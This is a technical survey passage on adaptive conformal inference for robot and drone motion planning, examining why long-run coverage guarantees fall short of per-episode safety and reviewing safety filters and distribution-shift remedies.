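A rule can meet the long-run target without using any data. If the region is the whole hall for 19 steps and empty for the next, and this cycle repeats, the miss rate is 5% at the end of every cycle. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a rule as a baseline called "Trivial Predictor", and *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar example with a maximum radius and a zero radius.

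The rule is worse than useless for a robot, because it lets the robot move only at the steps with a miss. The robot has to stand still when the region is the whole hall, since no path keeps the required margin, and it can move when the region is empty, since an empty region doesn't restrict its path. Every 20-step crossing contains a miss.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the loophole as a difference between two averages. Long-run coverage measures how far average coverage is from 95%, not the average gap between each step's coverage and 95%. Under the everything-or-nothing rule, the first is zero and the second is 9.5 percentage points (a gap of 5 points at 19 of every 20 steps and 95 points at the other).

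ACI itself sometimes behaves like this. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) studied a common variant that updates the radius directly, adding a fixed amount after a miss and subtracting a smaller one after a covered step. They proved that coverage keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A long enough streak of unusually large errors pushes the radius past the largest possible error, and such streaks keep recurring in an endless run. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it may be very rare when the step size is small.

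*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) closes the loophole by requiring correct coverage for each threshold separately. About 5% of the steps at which the robot used a 0.4-metre disc may be misses, and the same limit applies to every other radius. The everything-or-nothing rule fails this test. The requirement is still a long-run frequency, though, so it does not determine which of those steps will be misses.

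### A target of zero

If a positive target guarantees misses, the obvious remedy is to set α = 0. The update becomes α_{t+1} = α_t − γ·err_t, so the level never rises. ACI then makes at most (α_1 + γ)/γ misses in a run of any length, which is two misses when α_1 = γ = 0.05.

It achieves this by stopping the robot permanently after the second miss. The first miss lowers the level to 0, where the radius equals the largest score on the list. The second lowers it to −0.05, and every region from then on is infinite, so the robot cannot move. Either of those two misses could already have been a collision. Ruling out the first miss as well requires a level that starts below 0, which makes the regions infinite from the beginning.

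Keeping the regions finite removes the guarantee. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) clips α_t to the range from 0 to 1 after each update and shows that whenever a miss would have pushed α_t below 0, the clipped amount adds to the possible number of misses. If the errors keep exceeding the largest finite region, α_t stays at 0 and every step is a miss. The paper suggests reporting the total clipped amount, so the operator can at least see afterwards how much of the guarantee was lost.

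No update rule can guarantee coverage at the next step unless the region includes every place the pedestrian could be. If the region leaves out such a place, the pedestrian is there in some possible sequence. Srinivas (2025) makes the same point in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, that for arbitrary data, a guarantee about the next step essentially requires the region to be the whole space.

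Srinivas also shows what is possible when the values lie in a known bounded range. The method keeps its interval within a factor μ of the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight, or of a minimum width w if that is larger. The number of misses is then at most a constant times

(log(1/w)/log μ) × (αT + 1),

with w expressed as a fraction of the whole range. At α = 0 this limit stops growing with T but does not reach zero. Each miss means that the data have outgrown the interval by a certain factor, and this can happen only a few times before the interval spans the whole range. An episode that starts with a useful, small region can still contain one of those misses.

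### Later refinements and the single step

Any bound on the chance of a miss at a particular step therefore needs assumptions about the data. Gibbs and Candès gave such a bound in 2021. They assumed that the environment switches at random between regimes, such as quiet and busy, with fixed probabilities, and that the whole process, including α_t, has settled into a steady state. The chance of a miss at any given step, averaged over regimes, is then exactly α. An operator could divide a per-episode allowance among the steps, as with split conformal regions. The assumptions allow for a crowd that alternates between known patterns of behavior, but not for one whose behavior changes permanently.

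Within a regime, or at a particular level α_t, the chance of a miss can still be far from α. If the regimes do not differ and the score quantiles are perfect, the theorem limits the root-mean-square gap between this chance and α to √(γ/2), which is 5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 16 for γ = 0.05.

The best step size depends on how fast the environment changes, which the operator doesn't know. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run ACI with eight step sizes at once, from 0.001 to 0.128, and give more weight to those that have recently performed well. In simulations with abrupt changes, the combined method adapted faster than its competitors. They also bound the average distance between α_t and the ideal level over any interval of a chosen length, but the bound is too loose to certify anything over a single episode.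 For 500 steps without any shift, it allows a typical error of about 0.7, although useful levels lie between 0 and 1. The version that Gibbs and Candès recommend also loses exact convergence of the miss rate to α, although the bias they observed was small.

Angelopoulos and colleagues instead shrink the step size over time, roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.6. The miss rate still converges to α for any sequence. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, with continuous scores and a unique target quantile, the coverage at each step also converges to 1 − α. This is per-step coverage in the limit, under assumptions close to those of ordinary split conformal prediction.

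A shrinking step size makes the radius adapt more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1 and a 10% target, the step size after 10,000 steps is about 0.004. If forecast errors suddenly grow by 0.2, the radius takes 56 misses to catch up, compared with five for a constant step size of 0.05. The worst-case limit on the long-run error is also weaker, at 5 percentage points after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.2 percentage points for the constant step size. The operator can raise the step size again after detecting a shift, and the long-run guarantee still holds if these resets are rare enough.

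Liang, Ren and Chen build the detection into their algorithm, which keeps a fixed radius while recent coverage looks right and starts recalibrating when it doesn't. They prove that the average gap between each step's coverage and the target shrinks to zero if the distribution changes only occasionally or drifts slowly. But the proof requires successive steps to be independent, and the steps of a crossing depend on one another.

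Adaptation can also be delayed because, after a shift, the list of scores still contains errors that an older model made on older data. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute all the errors on the list after each new observation, as if the current model had made every past prediction without seeing its answer. This would normally require retraining the model once for each stored observation, but for certain regression methods a formula gives the same result with little computation. Their intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage close to the target.

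The theoretical guarantee is unchanged because Jun and Ohn still use the ACI update to set the level. Their paper reverses the conventions, presumably by misprint, so that the region is empty when the level is below 0 and infinite when it is above 1. Taken literally, this would mean that once a few misses pushed the level below 0, every later region would be empty, and each resulting miss would lower the level further.

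### The cost of a strict long-run limit

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, November 2026) examines how much a long-run guarantee harms coverage at individual steps when the data are well behaved. It considers methods whose miss rate over the first T steps stays within κ/T^β of α, for every T and any data sequence. A larger β means a stricter limit, and ACI with a constant step size satisfies the strictest, β = 1.

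For an ideal predictor with an independent 5% chance of a miss at each step, the number of misses in 10,000 steps would have a standard deviation of about 22. ACI with γ = 0.05 must keep that number between 480 and 502, a range the ideal predictor would miss more often than not. ACI therefore has to make its regions larger or smaller than the ideal ones to correct for chance variation.

Gui and colleagues prove that when β is at most 1/2, a method can satisfy the long-run limit for every sequence and still approach the right coverage on independent data as fast as split conformal prediction does. When β is above 1/2, no method can do both, because the total deviation over T steps must grow at least as fast as T^β. Their method reaches the best possible rate in both cases. It uses ordinary split conformal regions until one more miss or one more covered step could break the limit, then outputs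 the whole space to prevent a miss or the empty set to force one. ACI with decaying steps accumulates deviation faster than their method for every β strictly between 0 and 1.

For independent data, split conformal prediction bounds the chance of a single miss quite tightly. After 10,000 steps, the chance of a miss given everything observed so far differs from α, on average, by at most about half a percentage point. For arbitrary sequences, the new method, like the others, guarantees only the long-run miss rate.

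The forced empty sets are strange for a robot, because they are deliberate misses that serve only to keep coverage from being too high. The theory allows an operator to leave them out. Gui and colleagues also treat limits that differ above and below the target, and the looser of the two determines how much the rate worsens. A strict upper limit on misses with no lower limit therefore does not worsen the rate at all. The only intervention left is then to declare the whole hall occupied, which makes the robot wait.

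## Controllers built on adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) tests an MPC that takes its safety margins from ACI on a drone with a frisbee flying towards it. Unlike a robot among pedestrians, the drone cannot stop and wait when the ACI region covers the whole space.

The drone's planner looks ten steps ahead, so it needs ten radii, one for each look-ahead distance, each with its own level α_t. To update the five-step level, the controller compares the frisbee's current position with the forecast made five steps ago. It then applies the new radius to the five-step forecast it makes now. Strictly, the update calibrates the radius for the forecast that comes due at the next step, not the one made now. Dixit and colleagues concede that using the radius for the new forecast would be justified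 only if the errors were independent and identically distributed, but they consider it a good approximation. Their theorem doesn't depend on this approximation because, like the closed-loop theorem for split conformal regions, it needs only the one-step radius.

### What the theorem leaves out

Dixit and colleagues set out to find a controller that satisfies

P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for every t ≥ 0.

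This is safety at each step taken alone, which is already less than a safe episode. The theorem proves something weaker still. With the ACI target α set to δ, and c evaluated at the T steps after the start,

(1/T) · Σ P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α − (α_1 + γ)/(Tγ).

Only the average of the probabilities has a lower limit, so the drone could be very unsafe at some steps if it is safe enough at the others.

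Multiplying the permitted shortfall by T gives a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, Tα + α_1/γ + 1. This limit is above 1 for every horizon, target and step size the theorem allows, so the theorem can never rule out the possibility that every episode contains a violation. The drone plans 20 times a second, so a three-second flight has 60 steps. With α, α_1 and γ all equal to 0.05, the limit for that flight is five expected unsafe steps.

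The theorem also assumes that the planner always finds a solution, which conflicts with how ACI controls misses. The ACI bound depends on infinite regions whenever the level falls below zero, but no flight path can keep an infinite margin. Dixit and colleagues point out that a real obstacle can accelerate only so much in one step, so the error has a maximum, R_max. Using R_max in place of infinity would resolve the conflict, provided the planner can find a path with that margin. In practice, though, they also clip the level to between 0 and 1, which weakens the bound.

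### The frisbee simulations

Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated throws for each of two allowances, 2.5% and 5%. They compared ACI with two other ways of setting the margin. One, a distributionally robust method from their group's earlier work, uses the variance of resampled forecasts. The other treats forecast errors as Gaussian and estimates their size with a Kalman filter.

| | ACI | Resampled variance | Gaussian |
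|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible runs, δ = 2.5% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Success among feasible runs, δ = 2.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance, δ = 2.5% | 2.91 | 14.2 | 5.27 |
| Feasible runs, δ = 5% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Success among feasible runs, δ = 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance, δ = 5% | 2.74 | 4.97 | 4.25 |

The ACI drone let the frisbee come much closer than the other two drones did and still avoided it in nearly every feasible run. Dixit and colleagues present this as the benefit of adaptive regions. It is a real benefit, because a drone that needs less room can fly through more places.

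But the success rates leave out the runs in which the planner found no solution. With ACI and the 2.5% allowance, the planner found a solution in 838 runs, and about seven of those ended in a collision. The paper doesn't report what happened in the other 162. The drone is therefore known to have dodged about 83% of all throws with ACI and 97% with the Gaussian method. With the 5% allowance, the figures are 81% and 98%.

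The theorem doesn't cover these successes, but they are evidence about episodes. There were no collisions in 809 feasible runs, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision probability of such a run is just under 0.4%. This limit is far stronger than anything the theorem implies for a single flight, but it doesn't extend to infeasible runs.

Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible runs to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large. They suggest adding a backup controller or using planning methods that ensure recursive feasibility. The approach of Stamouli and colleagues would not transfer directly, because it relies on a joint probability that the old and new regions hold. ACI provides no such probability, so it does not guarantee the safety of a position that clears only an old region.

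### When most episodes contain a violation

A later controller shows that safety can be good on average but much worse in a single episode. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) moved a simulated robot across a grid among recorded pedestrians. The robot was unsure of its own position, and a "shield" built from ACI regions removed any action that might bring it too close to a pedestrian. They define safety as the long-run average probability of staying at least half a grid cell away from pedestrians, and they set a target of 95%.

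The shielded robot met the target in every setting, keeping its distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. These "safety rates" are the share of time within a run, not the share of runs without a violation.

In the busiest scene, with 160 to 200 pedestrians, the safety rate was 95.1% to 96.3%. The closest approach in a run averaged 0.24 to 0.28, about half the required distance if the paper measures both in grid cells. Given the reported standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.16, at least three runs in five must have contained a violation, which makes them unsafe under the "for all t" definition even though the controller achieved its stated goal.

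### A safety filter with an adaptive threshold

A safety filter uses a backup controller, which the drone lacked. The filter lets a task policy control the system until an action looks dangerous, then switches to the backup controller. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses ACI to decide when to switch.

The ACoFi filter uses a neural network to give each state a safety value. A positive value should mean that the system can still avoid failure, and a negative value that it can't. For each action proposed by the task policy, the network predicts the value that will result. One step later, a new camera image yields a second estimate of that value. The nonconformity score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't.

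ACI computes an error margin q from the past scores. ACoFi subtracts q from the predicted value, with a correction for discounting, and switches to the backup policy if the result is at or below a small threshold ε. After too many misses, q becomes infinite and the backup takes over immediately.

The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the learned value at the next state falls below the bound that ACoFi computed beforehand at no more than a fraction α of steps. As a corollary, actions by the task policy push the learned value below ε at no more than a fraction α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues accurately call this a "soft" safety guarantee, because the limit is a long-run average and concerns a network's output. A state with a positive learned value may still be one from which the car will crash. The paper also does not certify that the backup policy is safe.

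The corollary also applies the same limit to the steps driven by the task policy alone, which does not follow from a limit on all steps. In one experiment with α = 0.2, the backup drove 424 of 1,000 steps on average. If misses occurred at 20% of all steps, and all of them fell on the 576 steps that the task policy drove, the miss rate on those steps would be 35%.

When α_t exceeds 1, standard ACI forces a miss, but ACoFi sets q to zero, so a step still counts as covered if the network did not overestimate. The upper limit on the miss rate still holds, but α_t can keep rising under the published update rule. With α = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, 1,000 covered steps would raise α_t from 0.2 to 10.2, and it would take 230 misses in a row to bring it back to 1. Until then, the filter would add no margin for error.

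### How ACoFi performed

Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated car that moves forward and is controlled only by steering. They trained the network on normal driving, then added random disturbances to speed, steering or both. Each entry in the table is the average number of steps per run, out of roughly 600, at which the learned value was below the threshold.

| Conditions | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi, α = 0.2 |
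|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

ACoFi did better than the fixed threshold in all four conditions but used the backup more often (22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18). The guarantee does little to explain this result, because it allows unsafe values at 20% of steps, or about 120 per run, and even the unfiltered task policy stayed well below that.

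In the second, harder test, a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The learned value was unsafe at 287 steps per run without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi, depending on α.

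These counts are all based on the learned value, not on collisions. If the network is wrong, its estimate of the danger can be wrong and the violation can also go uncounted. *When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, demonstrates the first failure with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it travelled 50% faster than in training. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after that, so the margin did not grow, and the car hit an obstacle. The score compares two estimates from the same network, and both can be wrong in the same direction.

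### Three designs and what they prove

Three 2026 designs, including Cao and Bansal's filter, change ACI to make it more useful for control. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* extends ACI to several steps at once, and *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes it respond to the severity of a violation.

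| Design | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Staggered thresholds | Averaged over a long run, the probability of staying safe throughout the next planning horizon is at least 1 − α. |
| Cost-aware ACI | In the long run, violations occur at no more than a fraction α of steps, and their average cost is at most α/β. |
| Capped radius | In at least 1 − α_cal of episodes, the fraction of steps with a miss stays below a stated limit. |

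The staggered method is for a drone whose model of the wind and other unknown forces keeps learning in flight. Its score is the largest accumulated gap between predicted and measured motion over one planning horizon. Because feedback is delayed, the method keeps ten thresholds for a ten-step horizon and updates them in turn. Each threshold covers a whole horizon, so the guarantee applies to ten consecutive steps at once, though still as an average over starting times.

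In the simulation, the drone planned 20 times a second and had five seconds to fly past three obstacles. After the first half second, each threshold would be updated only about nine times, far too few for a limit theorem to describe the flight. The bound on the unknown force held 98.8% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the drone got through a narrow gap. When the margin came from a disturbance observer instead, the bound held only half the time and the drone hit an obstacle. Each result comes from a single illustrative flight. The theorem also assumes a known limit on how fast the unknown force changes. The simulated force includes Gaussian noise, which breaks that assumption if the simulator draws new noise at each step.

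Wu and colleagues object to what they call the "severity-blindness" of standard ACI, which makes the same correction after a near miss as after a disaster. Their update replaces the miss indicator err_t with

L_t = err_t · (1 + β·cost_t),

where the cost runs from 0 to 1 and is zero unless the system has left its safe set. A larger β makes the margin grow more after a serious violation. Since L_t averages α in the long run, costly violations use up the allowance faster and the method has to miss less often.

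On MountainCar, a standard control problem, this cut violations from 5.98% of steps to 1.53% at α = 0.1. In another test, the system left its safe set after its dynamics changed. Standard ACI had ten violations before the system recovered, and the cost-aware version had one.

Some of this advantage may come from missing less often. On MountainCar, standard ACI with α = 0.01 had fewer violations (0.89%), a lower average cost and better task performance than the cost-aware version with α = 0.1. An operator comparing the two should therefore also try standard ACI with a stricter target. However, the cost-aware version has a separate proven limit on cost, which a stricter target alone doesn't provide in the same form.

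Wu and colleagues replace the infinite region with the largest possible prediction error, as R_max would for the drone, and leave the level unclipped. Their theorems require that every state the system reaches has an action that is acceptable even with that margin. They suggest a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering. The requirement is strong just after a violation, when the system would have to get from outside the safe set to well inside it in a single step.

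### A cap calibrated on whole trajectories

Cao and Bansal's filter uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state in a compressed internal form. The score is the error between each prediction and the state inferred from the next camera image. ACI turns these errors into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius.

They cap the radius at q_max, which they calibrate on whole trajectories. For each calibration trajectory, they find an error size that at most a fraction α_traj of its steps exceed. They then apply the conformal quantile to these numbers. For a new exchangeable episode of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

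fraction of steps with a miss ≤ α + α_traj + r_T,

where r_T is the usual finite-time term of ACI.

This is the only one of the three results that gives a probability for a single episode, but the event still includes episodes with misses. In the simulated robot-arm experiments, α was 0.2, α_traj 0.1 and α_cal 0.05. For a 100-step episode, r_T is 0.17, so the theorem allows misses at up to 47% of steps in 95% of episodes. ACI's tighter upper margin would reduce the 47% to 35%.

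If Cao and Bansal calibrated the cap q_max on the largest error in each trajectory and always used it as the radius, without ACI, they would get the stronger guarantee of trajectory-level coverage, as with the maximum score. ACI can only shrink the radius below q_max. This makes the filter less cautious when the model is predicting well, but it loses the guarantee of an episode without misses.

The reduced caution seems worthwhile in the researchers' experiments. They replayed failed and successful attempts in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the model old camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best competing filter. They still state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee, and they warn that the filter's own interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration trajectories contain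 no recovery actions.

### The dispute over safety-critical use

Cleaveland and colleagues call ACI's guarantees "insufficient in safety-critical applications". Three of them, Matthew Cleaveland, George Pappas and Lars Lindemann, also co-wrote the frisbee paper. More recent papers repeat the objection. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states that average-time guarantees "do not ensure pointwise safety", and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) lists such guarantees among the undesirable features of existing methods.

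The ACI limits hold for runs of any length, so Cleaveland and colleagues are not quite right when they also describe the guarantees as only asymptotic. But the limits are too loose to help over a short run, as the five unsafe steps in a three-second flight show.

Dixit and colleagues defend ACI on the grounds that it needs no offline data and no stable distribution. This is a strong reason to use it when recorded episodes are missing or the crowd keeps changing. Without offline data, however, there is no finite radius at the start of a run. With a 5% target, the formula gives one only after 19 prediction errors have been recorded, or about one second of flight for the drone. More importantly, although an operator might have nothing better than ACI, that doesn't show that a limit on the average error rate is enough for one episode.

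Alternatives to ACI are sometimes available. Rahaman and colleagues assume that changes in the environment depend on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generator to produce synthetic trajectories for the current density, use these to calibrate one score per trajectory, and enlarge the regions to allow for the generator's errors. This gives a per-episode guarantee under changing conditions, but it requires a trustworthy limit on how far the synthetic data differ from reality. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain such a limit by bounding how strongly people can react to a change in the robot's plan. An operator who can justify neither limit is left with ACI or worst-case margins.

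Another defence is that the system can recover after a miss. Huriot and colleagues argue that a negative learned value does not make failure inevitable, and Wu and colleagues explicitly accept a formulation "permitting sparse violations" as long as the total harm stays limited. Whether this answers the objection depends on the safety property. If a cold store can be a degree too warm for a few minutes a day, a limit on how often violations happen and how much harm they do may be exactly what the operator needs, but if the violation is a collision, recovering afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

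Recovery could also support a per-episode claim when a violation takes several consecutive misses to develop. Suppose the operator caps the level at 0.05 and sets α and γ to 0.05, so that ACI misses at most twice in a row. If the operator can prove that two consecutive misses are harmless and that the controller can always respond to the largest region, no episode contains a violation. This argument depends mainly on the proof about the physical system. It would not help the drone, because a single bad forecast could put the drone in the frisbee's path.

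Huriot and colleagues also point out that ACoFi can keep adapting from one task to the next. If the same disturbance affects every task, the early ones calibrate the filter for the later ones, and the average over the whole deployment approaches its target. This suits an operator responsible for thousands of tasks whose requirement is itself a rate. It doesn't protect the early tasks, when the filter is still adjusting to its misses. A long series of easy tasks can also leave the filter with too small a margin for a difficult one.

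## When the controller changes the behaviour it is predicting

A per-episode guarantee requires new episodes to come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes, but the robot's behaviour can change that distribution. Suppose an operator records crossings around a cautious robot that never comes within two metres of anyone. People mostly walk straight on, so the forecast errors are small and calibration produces small discs. With these discs, the robot passes much closer to people, so they step aside, slow down or stop. The forecast errors grow, and discs that covered 95% of the recorded crossings cover a smaller share of the new ones.

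### The policy and data circle

The robot's policy affects how people walk. How they walk determines the forecast errors and hence the radii, which are part of the policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. ACI's long-run guarantee still holds here, because it assumes nothing about the data.

Recalibrating on new crossings doesn't necessarily help. Suppose people react less to a robot that keeps its distance, so that when the robot plans with discs of radius r metres, covering 95% of whole crossings requires a radius of 1 − r/2 metres. The operator starts with a radius of one metre, and after each round of crossings adopts the radius that would have covered 95% of the crossings in that round.

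| Round | Radius in use | Radius needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 0.75 m | 0.63 m |
| 4 | 0.63 m | 0.69 m |

The radii approach 0.67 metres, where the two columns agree, but the discs are too small in every second round. If people reacted so strongly that the needed radius fell by more than a metre for each metre added, the swings would grow instead.

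A larger radius isn't always safer, as it is in this example. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that use a barrier function to stay inside a safe set. The controller uses a learned model of the system and picks the input closest to the preferred one, subject to keeping the system safe even if the model is wrong by up to a margin r. The nonconformity score is the largest model error during a run.

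In one example, the state x must stay at or above zero, but the model wrongly predicts that a positive input raises x, when it lowers it. The calibration policy always applies an input of −0.3, which raises x, so every calibration run is safe, and in 90% of runs the model error is at most 1.34. A controller that uses 1.34 as its margin applies a large positive input to move x away from zero, and drives it below zero in every run. The example is extreme, but it shows that the safety rate under a correctly calibrated 90% guarantee can drop to zero when the policy changes.

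### Two settings without the circle

The planning theorems of Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not affect its environment. This assumption removes the circular dependence between the controller and its calibration data, so recordings made around any robot, or none, can be used for calibration. It is reasonable for a frisbee in flight, but not for pedestrians or other drivers.

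The problem also disappears if the operator fixes the policy first and then calibrates on runs of that policy, as Dietterich and Hostetler do. Only the policy, including its radii, has to stay fixed, so the robot can still replan at every step.

The policy needs a radius before calibration can supply one. An operator can guess a radius, say 0.7 metres, run the policy built with it, and approve the policy only if the calibrated threshold C is at most 0.7. This should work in the hall example, where a policy built with a radius of 0.7 requires only 0.65. The probability that the operator approves the policy and a new run then has a miss is at most δ. The miss rate among approved policies can exceed δ, for the same reason that cleared runs can be unsafe more often than δ. Each further attempt also gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

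The robot also has no guarantee during the calibration runs for each new policy. Three other remedies are meant to extend the guarantee to a new situation in advance, and each adds an assumption.

### Covering every nearby distribution

One remedy is to enlarge the threshold until it works for every distribution within a distance ε of the calibration distribution. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, do this for monitors that predict STL robustness. They measure distance with an f-divergence,

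D_f(D, D₀) = ∫ f(dD/dD₀) dD₀,

where D₀ is the calibration distribution, D is the new one, dD/dD₀ is the ratio of their densities, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = |z − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D₀ assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.03, an event with a 2% probability during calibration has a probability of at most 5% afterwards.

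To correct for total variation, the operator uses the usual formula with an allowance of δ − ε, so the threshold becomes the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ+ε)⌉-th smallest score. The shift can then add at most ε, for a total of δ. With δ = 5% and ε = 3%, the operator calibrates for 2% and needs at least 49 calibration runs instead of 19. Once ε reaches δ, the threshold is infinite however much data there is. Using a single score per run helps here too, because splitting δ equally over 20 steps would give finite thresholds only for an ε below 0.25%.

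The correction was tested with a 20% allowance on a simulated F-16 that had to stay at or above 60 feet. The calibration data came from adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to a single simulated flight, and the test data used a standard deviation of 3.5. The estimated ε of 0.142 moves the threshold from about the 80th percentile of the scores to the 94th. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the 80% target only with the correction, while the more conservative indirect methods reached it with or without it.

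In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a box to a target, show it to a human inspector on the way, and move slowly near the inspector. The box's starting area shifted by one centimetre in each direction between calibration and testing. The estimates of ε were 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect ones, and the indirect methods again covered more than 80% of test runs.

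In 2025, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to drone swarms, where requirements can also refer to connections between drones. For instance, a monitor might check that a drone always has a neighbour within range that meets some condition. In simulations, the drones flew among 14 obstacles at a reference speed of 6 for calibration and 5.9 for testing.

These small shifts use up much of the allowance. Moving a 20 by 20 centimetre square by one centimetre in each direction produces a total variation distance of almost 0.1 between the distributions of starting positions. The distance between whole trajectories must be at least as large, which would rule out a 5% allowance. In the F-16 example, the noise over 105 steps puts the trajectory distributions about 0.7 apart. The estimates are lower because they compare only the scores. Comparing scores is enough for the proof, but it means that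 an estimate made for one requirement can't simply be reused for another.

To validate the method, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε by comparing the scores of 800 or 1,000 trajectories from each distribution. An operator with 800 trajectories from the new distribution could run ordinary calibration on them and wouldn't need ε. Before deployment, the operator chooses ε by judgement. Both papers suggest treating it as a robustness parameter, as engineers do in robust control. The operator might base it on how much the scores differed between halls where the robot already works.

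If the true distance ε′ is larger than ε, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from δ to δ + ε′ − ε. With δ = 5%, ε = 3% and a true distance of 10%, up to 12% of episodes could contain a miss.

Enlarging a monitor's threshold doesn't change the system, because the monitor only observes it. In a planner, a larger threshold changes the robot's behaviour, so ε has to cover the resulting distribution. Total variation also ignores how far people move. If everyone reliably steps ten centimetres further aside than before, the total variation distance can be close to 1, even though adding ten centimetres to the radius would restore coverage.

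### Updating the policy with a bound on people's reactions

In their 2025 planning paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound the shift in metres instead of probability. Their algorithm works in rounds.

1. Start with a radius large enough to make the first policy safe, and plan with it.
2. Run this policy many times without changing it, and record the largest forecast error in each run.
3. Compute a quantile q of these errors at a level slightly above 1 − δ. With 95% confidence, q then covers at least 1 − δ of further runs under the same policy.
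4. Choose a new radius r′ and the policy planned with it, so that r′ ≥ q + β × (change in policy).
5. Run the new policy and repeat.

The change in policy is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any step. The sensitivity constant β bounds how far a pedestrian's position at any step can change per unit of that difference.

The proof compares two walks by the same pedestrian with the same intentions, one with the old policy running and one with the new. The two paths differ by at most β times the change in policy, and so do the largest forecast errors. Adding this amount to q therefore covers the new policy before it has run. Because the score is the largest error in a run, the guarantee is per-episode. It holds with 95% confidence over the calibration data, provided the open-loop planner finds a solution.

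Step 4 is still circular, because the new radius determines the new policy and the change in policy determines how large the radius must be. One solution is to search by bisection, calling the planner for each candidate radius. A faster one assumes that the inputs change by at most L_U for each unit of radius. With κ = β × L_U, the condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|, where r is the old radius. If κ is below 1 and q is at most r, the smallest solution is

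r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

If q is larger than r, the solution is (q − κr)/(1 − κ). In the hall example, changing the radius by one metre changes the required radius by half a metre, so κ = 0.5. Starting from r = 1 and q = 0.5, the rule for q below r gives 0.67 metres, which is exactly the radius the new policy requires. Plain recalibration would have given 0.5 metres. In general, the paper proves that the radii converge, up to sampling error, only if κ is below 1/3.

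Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away faster when the car is closer. The forecaster did not account for this reaction. With a 10% allowance and 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled within a few rounds, and both coverage and safety stayed at or above 90%. Each run lasted only five steps of 0.1 time units. In some settings κ was not below 1, so they used local estimates of κ as a tuning parameter. They acknowledge that this departs from the theory, so the results support the algorithm but not the guarantee.

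### Finding the sensitivity constant

The proof derives β from limits on how strongly each part of the system responds to the others, and these limits compound over time. In the pedestrian case study, if the car stays at least 0.8 units away, the formula gives a β of about 0.22 for five steps. For 20 steps it gives about 6.7, which would allow a one-unit change in the car's speed to move the pedestrian by up to 6.7 units. The pedestrian's reaction speed never exceeds one unit, so the actual change over those 20 steps, or two time units, can't exceed 4.

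The researchers instead estimated β by running policies slightly to either side of the current one. A simulator can replay the same pedestrian for each policy, but a real person can't repeat a crossing with identical intentions. An operator could instead use physical limits, such as how far anyone can deviate at walking speed, but these produce very large discs over a long episode.

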